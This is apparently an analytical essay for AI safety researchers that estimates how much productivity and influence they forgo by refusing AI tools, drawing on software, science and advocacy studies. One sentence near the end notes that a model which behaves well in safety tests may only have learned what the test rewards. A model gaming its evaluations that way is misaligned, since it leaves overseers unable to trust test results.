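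The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may simply find more uses for AI, so heavy use may not have caused all of the increase. Still, someone who dislikes AI and would only dabble in it probably doesn't lose much by giving it up. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Safety researchers often write new code for each experiment, which is closer to work in the newer repositories.

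Pull requests grew in size as well as number, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, but each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests. The company handed much of the reviewing to AI, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. He and his colleagues caution that their figures don't measure the value of the extra code. They regard the results as an upper limit for the industry because the company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged it.

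In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens to extra code after someone writes it, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

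| What developers produced | Factor of increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

A researcher could honestly report a U of 17 or 1.3 for the same people, depending on which row they chose. Releases come closest to finished work, but they may still exaggerate the benefit. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

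Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people's inability to keep up with the AI, since someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other, while at a high value, either could replace the other. At 0.25, producing more code adds little unless people also do more of the surrounding work.

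*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, also found a bottleneck in code review. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise in proportion. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A safety researcher who writes code for their own experiments can skip some of this review, but someone still has to check that the experiment tests what it was supposed to test.

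### An estimate for AI researchers

Employees of AI companies have the best access to AI and the most practice with it, so they may show how large U can get. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate U for researchers at Anthropic from one published figure. The company had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa used a standard economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, in which research depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning and writing:

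Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, research output grows by a factor of U = M^β. Kwa took β to be 0.5, so when M is 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Research output grows less than the amount of code because the other half of the job hasn't sped up.

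The Cobb–Douglas model assumes a particular elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Kwa tried elasticities from 0.3 to 3, and U stayed between 2.56 and 3.07. If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding more than eightfold to produce the same amount of code, which frees a lot of time for thinking. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the same output. These two effects almost cancel when M is about 8.

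The estimate depends much more on what the code is worth. AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

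Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on both of METR's trials, accepts that a U of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. He points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. The table gives U under each assumption for researchers who used to spend half or a fifth of their time coding.

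| Assumption about the extra code | Useful increase, M | U if β = 0.5 | U if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | 8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| It is 1.83 times as long as necessary | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| It is 1.5 times as long, and half is nearly worthless | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Kwa thinks all these problems are real but too small to bring U below 2, and settles on about 2.5. AI might also help with the non-coding half of the job. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

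The GitHub data give a reason to side with Rush. If we again assume that coding takes half of people's time, Kwa's formula converts the 17.3-fold increase in lines of code into a U of about 4.2. Yet releases rose only 1.3-fold. Releases aren't a perfect measure of value, and Anthropic's researchers may waste less code than the average GitHub user. But lines of code were clearly a poor guide to finished work in the one case where both figures are available.

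The pace of Anthropic's research provides another check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic then redacted. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speedup ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

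These figures describe the company's progress, which also depends on computing power. If AI helps mainly by making researchers more productive, U for those researchers must be higher than these figures. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that research speeds up in proportion to U^0.55 when computing power stays the same. If AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, U is about 2.9, close to Kwa's original estimate. But the range of possible speedups, from 1.1 to 2.9, gives a U anywhere from about 1.2 to more than 5, so the agreement is only weak evidence for that estimate.

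### Scientists, theorists and writers

Outside software, most of the evidence comes from asking people how much time AI saves them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. A scientist who saves seven hours and still works 40 does work that would take 47 hours without AI, so U is about 1.18. For a 50-hour week, it is 1.14. Google, which sells AI tools, carried out the study with MIT FutureTech.

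Even 1.18 may be too high. The scientists also spent a lot of time checking AI's output, which Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes as giving back some of the gains. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Producing ideas faster is worth little to a scientist who already had more than they could test. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says that the kinds of task AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. Many AI safety experiments run entirely on computers, so the researchers needn't wait for a laboratory, though they may have to wait for computing power.

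Time savings also vary widely around the average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults. Only 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Eight hours on top of a 40-hour week gives a U of 1.2, without adjusting for exaggeration. More than half of workers didn't use AI regularly. Time savings rose with education and seniority, so a typical safety researcher would be more likely than most people to save a lot of time.

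Theorists may gain less, because much of their work is trying to understand something. In *Large Language Models in Math*, the mathematician Pixton (2026) estimated in August 2026 that language models were speeding up his research by at most about 15%, for a U of up to 1.15. He used them often and found them good at writing code, searching the literature and spotting simple mistakes, but those tasks had never taken up much of his time. His research was still limited mainly by his own understanding, which grew mostly through hours of thinking and conversation.

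AI could also waste Pixton's time. He once asked a model to prove a statement by a particular approach, and it produced an argument in four steps. The first contained a useful observation. He spent a few days trying to repair the other three, then gave up and found a better argument himself.

A theoretical alignment researcher gave a similar account on LessWrong, saying that language models worked best as an improved search engine and were almost always useless for anything novel, although they had recently begun to speed up coding dramatically. The researcher hadn't finished testing the newest models. Both accounts could go out of date quickly. Pixton mentioned that AI had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, with seemingly little human help. He thought such successes were still rare on hard problems, and that AI had more trouble with open-ended questions,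 such as finding a good description of a mathematical object, than with statements to prove or disprove. A safety theorist who can turn a question into a precise conjecture may therefore already gain far more than 15%, while one who is still working out what the question is may gain very little.

Writing is easier to hand over to AI than understanding is. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. This shows where scientists find AI convenient, but not how much time it saves them or whether it improves their papers. Demirer and colleagues reviewed earlier research on coding, writing, law, consulting and customer support, and found that most estimates of the productivity gain were between 15% and 50%. Most of the estimates are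 for early chatbots and autocomplete. Current models write better, but the researcher still has to decide what to argue and check that it's true.

For policy work, even the indirect evidence is thin. APPAM's survey showed that most public policy researchers use AI assistants, but not that they produce more or better analysis as a result. AI can help a policy analyst a lot with reading a bill or drafting a memo, but persuading an official to meet may depend on trust that took years to build.

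### A range for each kind of work

The ranges below are judgements rather than statistical estimates. They apply to the frontier tools of late 2026 and to people with enough practice to use them well.

| Kind of work | Plausible U | Output an abstainer forgoes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.3–3 | 23–67% | Several large studies, mostly of older models and commercial software |
| Empirical research | 1.2–2.5 | 17–60% | Self-reports and a disputed estimate for one company |
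| Theory | 1.0–1.3 | 0–23% | A few personal accounts |
| Writing | 1.1–1.5 | 9–33% | Mostly early chatbots, and few studies of researchers |
| Policy | 1.0–1.5 | 0–33% | No direct measurements |

For coding, the low end matches the increase in releases on GitHub, and the high end matches the heaviest users at the company that He and colleagues studied. Newer models probably make the true figure higher than either study measured. The range for empirical research runs from the scientists' reported time savings to Kwa's preferred estimate. A U of about 1.5 seems a reasonable middle value for someone who runs experiments on AI models and codes for part of the week, but 2 wouldn't be surprising.

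Few people do only one kind of work. A safety researcher with a 40-hour week might spend 12 hours coding, 12 hours writing and 16 hours thinking and in meetings. If U is 2.5 for the coding, 1.3 for the writing and 1 for the rest, the same work takes 4.8 + 9.2 + 16 = 30 hours with AI. Overall U is then about 1.33, and an abstainer forgoes a quarter of their possible output. Even if AI reduced the coding time to nothing, U would rise only to about 1.6. These figures assume the researcher keeps doing the same tasks, so they are a lower limit. The researcher could gain more by taking on valuable experiments that used to need too much code.

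The largest gap in the evidence is that no published trial seems to have compared safety researchers working with and without AI, or measured what happens when people who object to AI start using it. Objectors would begin without the practice that heavy users have, and might check every line of AI output because they distrust it. The checking would lower their U, though it might also catch some errors that faster users miss.

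## How does lost work become lost influence?

The last section described losses to individuals, which look smaller when averaged over a whole field. If a fifth of safety researchers refused AI and AI doubled everyone else's output, each abstainer would produce half as much as a user, but the field would lose only a tenth of its possible output. Losing that tenth could reduce the field's influence a lot or not at all, depending on what else limits its work and how people compete for jobs and attention.

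### From one person's loss to the field's

Suppose a field has N people, each of whom writes one report a month without AI and U reports with it. If a share f of them abstain, the users write N(1 − f)U reports and the abstainers write Nf. If everyone used AI, they would write NU. Dividing the actual total by NU gives:

output relative to full use = 1 − f(1 − 1/U)

Each abstainer forgoes 1 − 1/U of their possible output, so the field loses that fraction times the share of people who abstain. With 100 people, f = 0.2 and U = 2, the 80 users write 160 reports and the 20 abstainers write 20. The total is 180 instead of 200, a loss of 10%.

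The table shows the loss for three values of U. The lowest, about 1.3, is the last section's estimate for a week split between coding, writing and meetings. The highest, 2.5, is the top of that section's range for empirical research.

| U | Abstainer's output compared with a user's | Field's loss if 5% abstain | If 20% abstain | If 40% abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 77% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 9.2% |
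| 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 3% | 12% | 24% |

The field can never lose more than a fraction f of its potential output. If 20 people out of 100 abstain, their contribution becomes negligible compared with everyone else's as U grows, but the field still produces at least 80% of what it could have.

Influence often depends on how much a group produces compared with its rivals. Suppose, as an example, that 20% of people who worry about AI abstain, compared with 5% of people who don't worry. At U = 2, the worried group produces 90% of what it would if nobody abstained, and the other group produces 97.5%. The worried group's output per head is then about 92% of the other's, and if the groups are the same size, it produces 48% of the total. Its output per head would be about 96% of the other group's at U = 1.3 and 91% at U = 2.5.

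### Ability, money and competition

The formula assumes that everyone is equally productive. If they aren't, it should use s, the abstainers' share of the work the field would do if everyone used AI, instead of f. The loss is then s(1 − 1/U). Suppose the best fifth of researchers do four fifths of the work. If all of them abstain and nobody else does, the field loses 40% of its output at U = 2. If the same number of researchers abstain but all come from the rest of the field, it loses 2.5%.

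It's hard to say which case is closer to the truth. People who refuse a popular tool on principle may be unusually independent thinkers, which is useful in research, but they may also include many who would gain little from AI. The formula should use the abstainers' own U. The field loses less when a theorist with U = 1.1 abstains than when an average engineer with U = 2 does, even if the theorist produces three times as much.

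Researchers also need money and computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. If safety experiments follow the same rule and compute stays fixed, a field that loses 10% of its labour makes about 5.6% less progress. If funders instead allocate compute in proportion to the work researchers can do with it, compute also falls by 10%, and the field makes 10% less progress.

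A strict limit, such as a fixed budget, could remove the loss altogether. If a funder has money for 50 projects and receives 90 good proposals instead of 100, it still funds 50, though it has slightly fewer to choose from. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth complains that companies, funders and policymakers treat AI as something to sprinkle on science to speed it up, without asking what slows it down.

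There is some evidence against very strict limits, at least for AI companies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without compute holding it back, although compute could become a bottleneck later. Tadepalli's argument weakens this evidence, because faster researchers give a company a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. If Anthropic did so, its experience doesn't show what happens to researchers whose compute stays the same, which is more likely at a small safety non-profit.

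When people compete, though, a small gap in output can decide who gets a job or a grant. A simple model makes each person's chance of winning proportional to their output raised to a power k. If k is 1, the contest is like a lottery in which every report is a ticket. The higher k is, the more likely the most productive person is to win.

The table uses the same groups as before, with 20% abstaining in one and 5% in the other, and U = 2. In the third column, people compete for prizes individually. In the last column, each group pools its output and competes as a bloc, as two coalitions might when lobbying for and against a bill.

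| k | Abstainer's chance against one user | Worried group's share if individuals compete | Worried group's share if the groups compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 20% | 47% | 46% |
| 5 | 3% | 46% | 40% |

When people compete as individuals, fierce competition is disastrous for abstainers but makes little difference to the worried group's share. That group has 80 AI users to the other group's 95, so its share can't fall below about 46%. The safety field would keep most of its jobs and grants, but nearly all of them would go to people willing to use AI. The commenter on the 2023 boycott proposal made a similar prediction, that boycotters would lose their standing and their ideas would lose influence too. This loss matters most if abstainers hold views that other safety researchers don't.

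When the groups compete as blocs, the share keeps falling as k rises. But lobbying also depends on money and contacts, and writing 8% more reports is rarely the reason a campaign wins.

### Do scientists who use AI gain standing?

The largest study of AI use and scientific careers found big advantages for scientists who use AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, papers whose research had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75%.

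Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, or roughly 1.6 times as many per paper. They treated the last author on a paper as the project's leader, and estimated that junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years to reach that position, compared with 8.70 years for the others. AI users also seemed more likely to become leaders at all, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

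Most of the AI in the study consists of older methods for analysing data, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that classify images. These figures therefore don't measure how much researchers lose by refusing ChatGPT. A biologist who trained a network to recognise cells in 2017 counts as an AI user, but one who had a chatbot tidy up a paper in 2024 probably doesn't, because the abstract wouldn't mention it. The study also leaves out computer science, where much of the technical work on AI safety belongs.

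The direction of causation is also uncertain. In the analysis of careers, scientists counted as AI users if even one of their papers used AI, so prolific scientists were more likely to qualify. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with two papers would have a 1.5% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 40 papers would have a 26% chance. AI users would then look far more productive than other scientists even if AI had no effect on their output.

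Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were similar, and AI users still did better. They conclude that AI contributes to the advantage but acknowledge that they can't fully establish a causal link. Scientists with rich data, good funding or a talent for spotting fashionable methods may be more likely both to use AI and to succeed even without it.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the choice an abstainer faces. It compares scientists who began using language models to write papers with similar scientists who didn't, before and after the change. Each scientist is measured against their own earlier record, so lasting differences in talent can't explain the result. But the method can't rule out that some scientists started using a model because they had several papers to finish.

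Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers after adopting the models, depending on their field and background. Measured in papers, that is a U of about 1.24 to 1.89. Scientists post preprints online before peer review, so the extra papers had not necessarily convinced anyone.

Many of the extra papers that AI users publish may not deserve attention. Before language models, complex writing tended to go with better papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that the models reversed this relationship and led to an influx of papers with complex prose and little substance, so busy readers can no longer use complex writing as a quick sign of quality. If they rely more on the author's reputation instead, abstainers who are already well known lose little, but unknown abstainers have no obvious way to show that their work is better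 than that of competitors who publish more.

Extra papers also add less if they overlap. To measure how varied a set of papers is, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then took samples of 1,000 papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its furthest paper. That distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that more people were working on the same popular topics without building on each other's results.

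If a quarter of the extra work that AI makes possible duplicates other people's work, the effective U falls from 2 to 1.75, and the loss from 20% abstention falls from 10% to 8.6%. Abstainers might also keep working on questions that AI users neglect. However, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found was small. They link it to research that uses AI moving towards topics with plenty of data, so it may not happen with every tool.

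AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seems to have had the opposite effect. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold supplied the missing data, and researchers moved towards little-studied proteins. A tool that made neglected safety problems easier to study could likewise draw researchers to them.

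### When extra papers stop counting

Institutions can limit how much anyone gains from sheer volume. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* limits each author to 20 submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Authors who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field may submit only one paper.

A hiring committee could reduce the advantage of AI, but not remove it, by reading only three papers from each candidate. Suppose one candidate has written three papers without AI and another has written six with it, and each paper's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The abstainer's three papers score 50 on average. The user submits the best three of six, which score about 71 on average. The user's lead shrinks from twice as many papers to an average score about 1.4 times as high. It shrinks further if the AI-assisted papers are worse on average, or if the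 user can't answer questions about them.

ICLR's submission limits would help the abstainer if the same two people were both newcomers, but not if they were both established researchers. As newcomers, they could submit only one paper each, so the user's only remaining advantage would be a wider choice of which paper to send. As established researchers, they would have a limit of 20 papers, which neither comes near.

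Much of the safety field's work never goes through a conference. Researchers post on forums, publish reports on their own websites and brief officials. Nobody caps how much they write, but readers have limited time. An official with time for one AI briefing a week won't read a second just because it was written quickly, and may even find a briefing more credible if its writer abstains from AI tools. Doubling output probably matters more when each piece of work is useful by itself, such as finding a flaw in a safety test, than when everyone is competing for the same reader.

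### Keeping up with AI developers

Safety researchers could compete well for jobs and in public debate and still fall behind the technology. If AI companies speed up and safety researchers don't, less safety work gets done before each new level of capability arrives. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which gives a rough idea of how much safety researchers would have to speed up to keep pace.

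Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimate. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

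The acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

If a share f of the safety field abstains from AI tools and the rest produce U times as much with them, the field produces f + (1 − f)U times what it did without AI. If AI progress is now A times as fast as it was before AI helped with research, dividing that multiple by A gives the safety work done per step of AI progress, compared with before. The table assumes that the field stays the same size and that U = 1.5, the last section's middle value for people who run experiments on AI models.

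| Acceleration of AI progress, A | Everyone uses AI | 20% abstain | Everyone abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1.9 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 2.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

At METR's main estimate of A = 1.9, the safety field falls behind even if everyone in it uses AI. If a fifth of its members abstain, the figure drops slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74. If everyone abstained, the effect would be much more serious. To keep up with nobody abstaining, the field would need a U of 1.9, or about a quarter more people at U = 1.5.

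Outsiders may be unable to reach the same U as researchers at AI companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes Peter Wildeford's point that companies have stronger models than they release and run them with vastly more compute. Outside researchers have neither, even if they use every public tool. Safety researchers inside the companies may have both, but when METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusion.

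People also disagree about how much faster Anthropic's researchers have become. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must have multiplied their labour by far more than two. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more compute for training, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and compute doesn't grow faster, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.

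Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, but considers this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, though self-reports have misled METR before.

METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, assuming that Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out an effect from compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's equation, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays the same, but only twice as much if that compute also doubles.

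If Cotra is right and safety researchers could get a similar uplift, abstention would reduce output by much more than the earlier examples suggest. With 100 researchers and U = 10, full use would produce 1,000 reports a month. Twenty abstainers would reduce that by 180. This is only 18% of the total, but it is more than the whole field wrote each month before AI. The percentage is the relevant measure for a group competing for a share of attention, but the 180 missing reports could matter a great deal if the field has to finish a certain amount of work before dangerous systems arrive.

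The uplift may be smaller in safety work. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track broader abilities. A company can easily tell whether it has raised a benchmark score, but safety researchers often can't tell whether they have made a model safer, because a model that behaves well in a test may only have learned what the test rewards. AI may therefore speed up the companies' work more than the safety field's, regardless of who abstains from using it.

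All these calculations treat AI as multiplying a person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If agents began to do safety research largely unsupervised, the field's output would depend more on how many agents its organisations could afford than on how many people used AI. One director who refused to pay for agents could then reduce that output more than dozens of researchers who refused to use them.

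## Does refusing AI make an advocate more persuasive?

Refusing AI probably makes an advocate a little more persuasive if the advocate is asking other people to give up AI too. An advocate who wants governments to restrain AI companies has less to gain from refusing, and refusing may annoy an audience that already uses the tools. The evidence comes mostly from research on climate change and vegetarianism, because no published study seems to have tested AI safety advocates.

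### Why a sacrifice might convince people

Giving up something useful out of a belief that AI might kill everyone is harder to fake than stating the belief. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, by Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, sets out a theory of why such actions persuade. In its standard example, someone who eats a mushroom that may be poisonous almost certainly believes it is safe, while someone who only says so could be lying. An action works as a signal when it makes sense for people who hold the belief but would mean a large loss for people who don't.

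Refusing AI only partly fits this description. A person who thinks the tools are useless gives up almost nothing by refusing them, so refusal alone doesn't show that someone fears them. An official who hears only that an advocate doesn't use ChatGPT may guess that the reason is electricity or copyright, so the advocate still has to explain the real reason.

How much the audience learns also depends on how common refusal is. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an advocate sincerely expects a catastrophe, and that 20% of sincere advocates refuse AI, compared with 5% of insincere ones. Learning that the advocate refuses AI raises the official's estimate to 80%, while learning that the advocate uses it lowers the estimate only to 46%. But if 90% of sincere advocates refused AI, learning that this one used it would lower the estimate to about 10%. A successful campaign for abstention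 within the safety field would therefore make the remaining users look much less sincere.

Refusal could also make an advocate less believable. Credibility depends on being well informed as well as sincere, so people may doubt a warning about what AI can do if it comes from someone who has never tried it. They may also see total refusal as a sign of extreme views in general.

### Climate researchers and solar campaigners

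Climate researchers face a similar problem when their own carbon footprints are large. Attari, Krantz and Weber first tested its effect in *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016). Participants read about a researcher's talk and then learned how much the researcher flew or how much energy they used at home. On a scale from −1 to +1, average credibility was 0.55 for researchers who revealed low home energy use when a listener asked, and 0.00 for those who revealed high use.

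Participants cared more about energy use at home than about flying. The researchers later called this surprising in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, because flying contributes much more to a researcher's footprint. People may excuse flights as part of the job. If so, they may also excuse a policy analyst who uses Claude at work, whatever they think of Anthropic.

In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) then asked whether the effect extends to policy support. They recruited 3,646 American adults online and had them read about a leading climate researcher giving a talk. The researcher advised the audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, and also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. A listener then asked about the researcher's own home. Some participants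 read that it was modest and ran on green electricity, while others read that it was large, with a high energy bill and no such improvements.

The researcher's average credibility was 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. Support for the recommended policy changed much less. For five of the six policies, it was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the researcher had the large home. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

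The credibility score exaggerates the damage because one of its six questions was whether the researcher's behaviour matched their advice. A participant who moved from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" on that question alone would lower the score by a third of a point, without trusting the researcher's science any less. The change in policy support better measures what an advocate loses. Even that change may not last, since Attari and colleagues measured opinions only once, straight after people read the story.

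Solar campaigns provide evidence of what people actually do. Between 2012 and 2015, 56 Connecticut towns ran a scheme to get residents to install solar panels, each with a volunteer "ambassador" to promote it. About a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the scheme themselves. Kraft-Todd and colleagues found that these ambassadors' towns had about 19 more installations than the other towns, though the data were consistent with anything from 4 to 34. The near-final draft of the paper puts the increase at 38%.

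Ambassadors who installed panels might have been keener volunteers. The researchers therefore used the suitability of each ambassador's house for solar panels, which depends on factors such as shade and roof shape and should be unrelated to enthusiasm. This method gave a larger estimate, of 27 extra installations. But the estimate doesn't separate the effect of the ambassador's example from the effect of what they learned by installing panels, such as how to answer a neighbour's questions about the installer and the paperwork. With AI, an advocate who abstains sets an example but lacks the first-hand knowledge that a user has.

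In the follow-up online experiments, everyone read the same description of the scheme, and the ambassador's choice still mattered. Among 200 participants, the average stated likelihood of installing panels was 5.06 out of 7 if the ambassador had installed them and 3.97 if not. In another experiment, with 399 people, participants also read that they had overheard the ambassador talking in confidence about solar power. The average was 4.89 if the ambassador had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 if the ambassador had panels but privately thought they weren't worth having.

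So the ambassador's action mattered mostly as evidence of belief, and other evidence could take its place. An AI safety advocate can supply such evidence without refusing AI, for example by leaving a well-paid job at an AI company. PauseAI similarly says protesting shows that its members are willing to spend "time and energy" on the issue.

### What climate scientists gave up by flying less

Critics have long faulted climate advocates for their lifestyles. After the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change, a series of news articles attacked him for his home's energy use. Climate scientists are open to the same criticism, since their work gives most of them a larger carbon footprint than the average person's. Attari and colleagues recommend answering it by setting an example, and note that a growing number of academics are calling for less flying.

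A scientist who sets that example can lose part of their audience. Corinne Le Quéré, who directed the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research partnership, stopped flying except to meetings on international climate policy or in support of international development. Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* reports that when other conferences invited her, she offered to speak by video, and they often turned her down. She said she was far enough along in her career to miss some events. Another scientist, Swann, said it was harder for early-career scientists like her, who had to present their work at conferences to improve their chances of a permanent post.

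For the same reason, abstaining from AI probably hurts junior researchers more than established ones. A well-known professor who gives up AI can still get a meeting with a minister, but someone applying for their first policy job may never get to explain their principles to anyone influential.

Researchers may be able to regain credibility by flying less, without giving it up entirely. In a second study, Attari and colleagues randomly assigned 1,772 people to read one of six stories about a researcher's flying or home energy use. In one, he used to fly all over the world to give talks but had stopped flying. In another, he now flew to only two talks a year and gave the rest by video. Either change brought his credibility to about the level of a researcher who had never flown much. People judged him on his current behavior, so an advocate who stops or cuts back on using AI after years of heavy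 use might lose little credibility for the earlier use.

### Resentment of people who refuse

People often dislike those who refuse something on moral grounds, even when they respect the principle. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous", "annoying" or "crazy". Yet on average the students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than other people.

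The resentment seems to come from feeling judged. The students expected vegetarians to see a moral gap between the two groups about nine times as large as the gap the students themselves saw. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative their words were. In a second study, 255 meat-eaters rated vegetarians either before or after answering questions about how vegetarians would judge them. Those who answered the questions first gave harsher ratings, but by only 0.17 points on a seven-point scale.

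The vegetarians' example may still have persuaded people. The group that rated vegetarians more harshly also defended eating meat slightly less, by 0.23 points out of seven, though this could have been chance. One explanation Minson and Monin suggest is that people who had already criticised vegetarians no longer needed to defend themselves by praising meat. An advocate who refuses AI might likewise annoy people and still make them a little less comfortable using it.

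The reaction also depends on what the audience has already done. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment by Monin, Sawyer and Marquez in which participants had to pick a burglar from a set of suspects, and the evidence pointed to the only black man. People who just watched preferred someone who refused to choose and called the task offensive, but people who had already accused the black suspect disliked that person. Most of the policy researchers in APPAM's survey had already used AI assistants, so an advocate who tells them about refusing AI is mostly talking to people who made the opposite choice.

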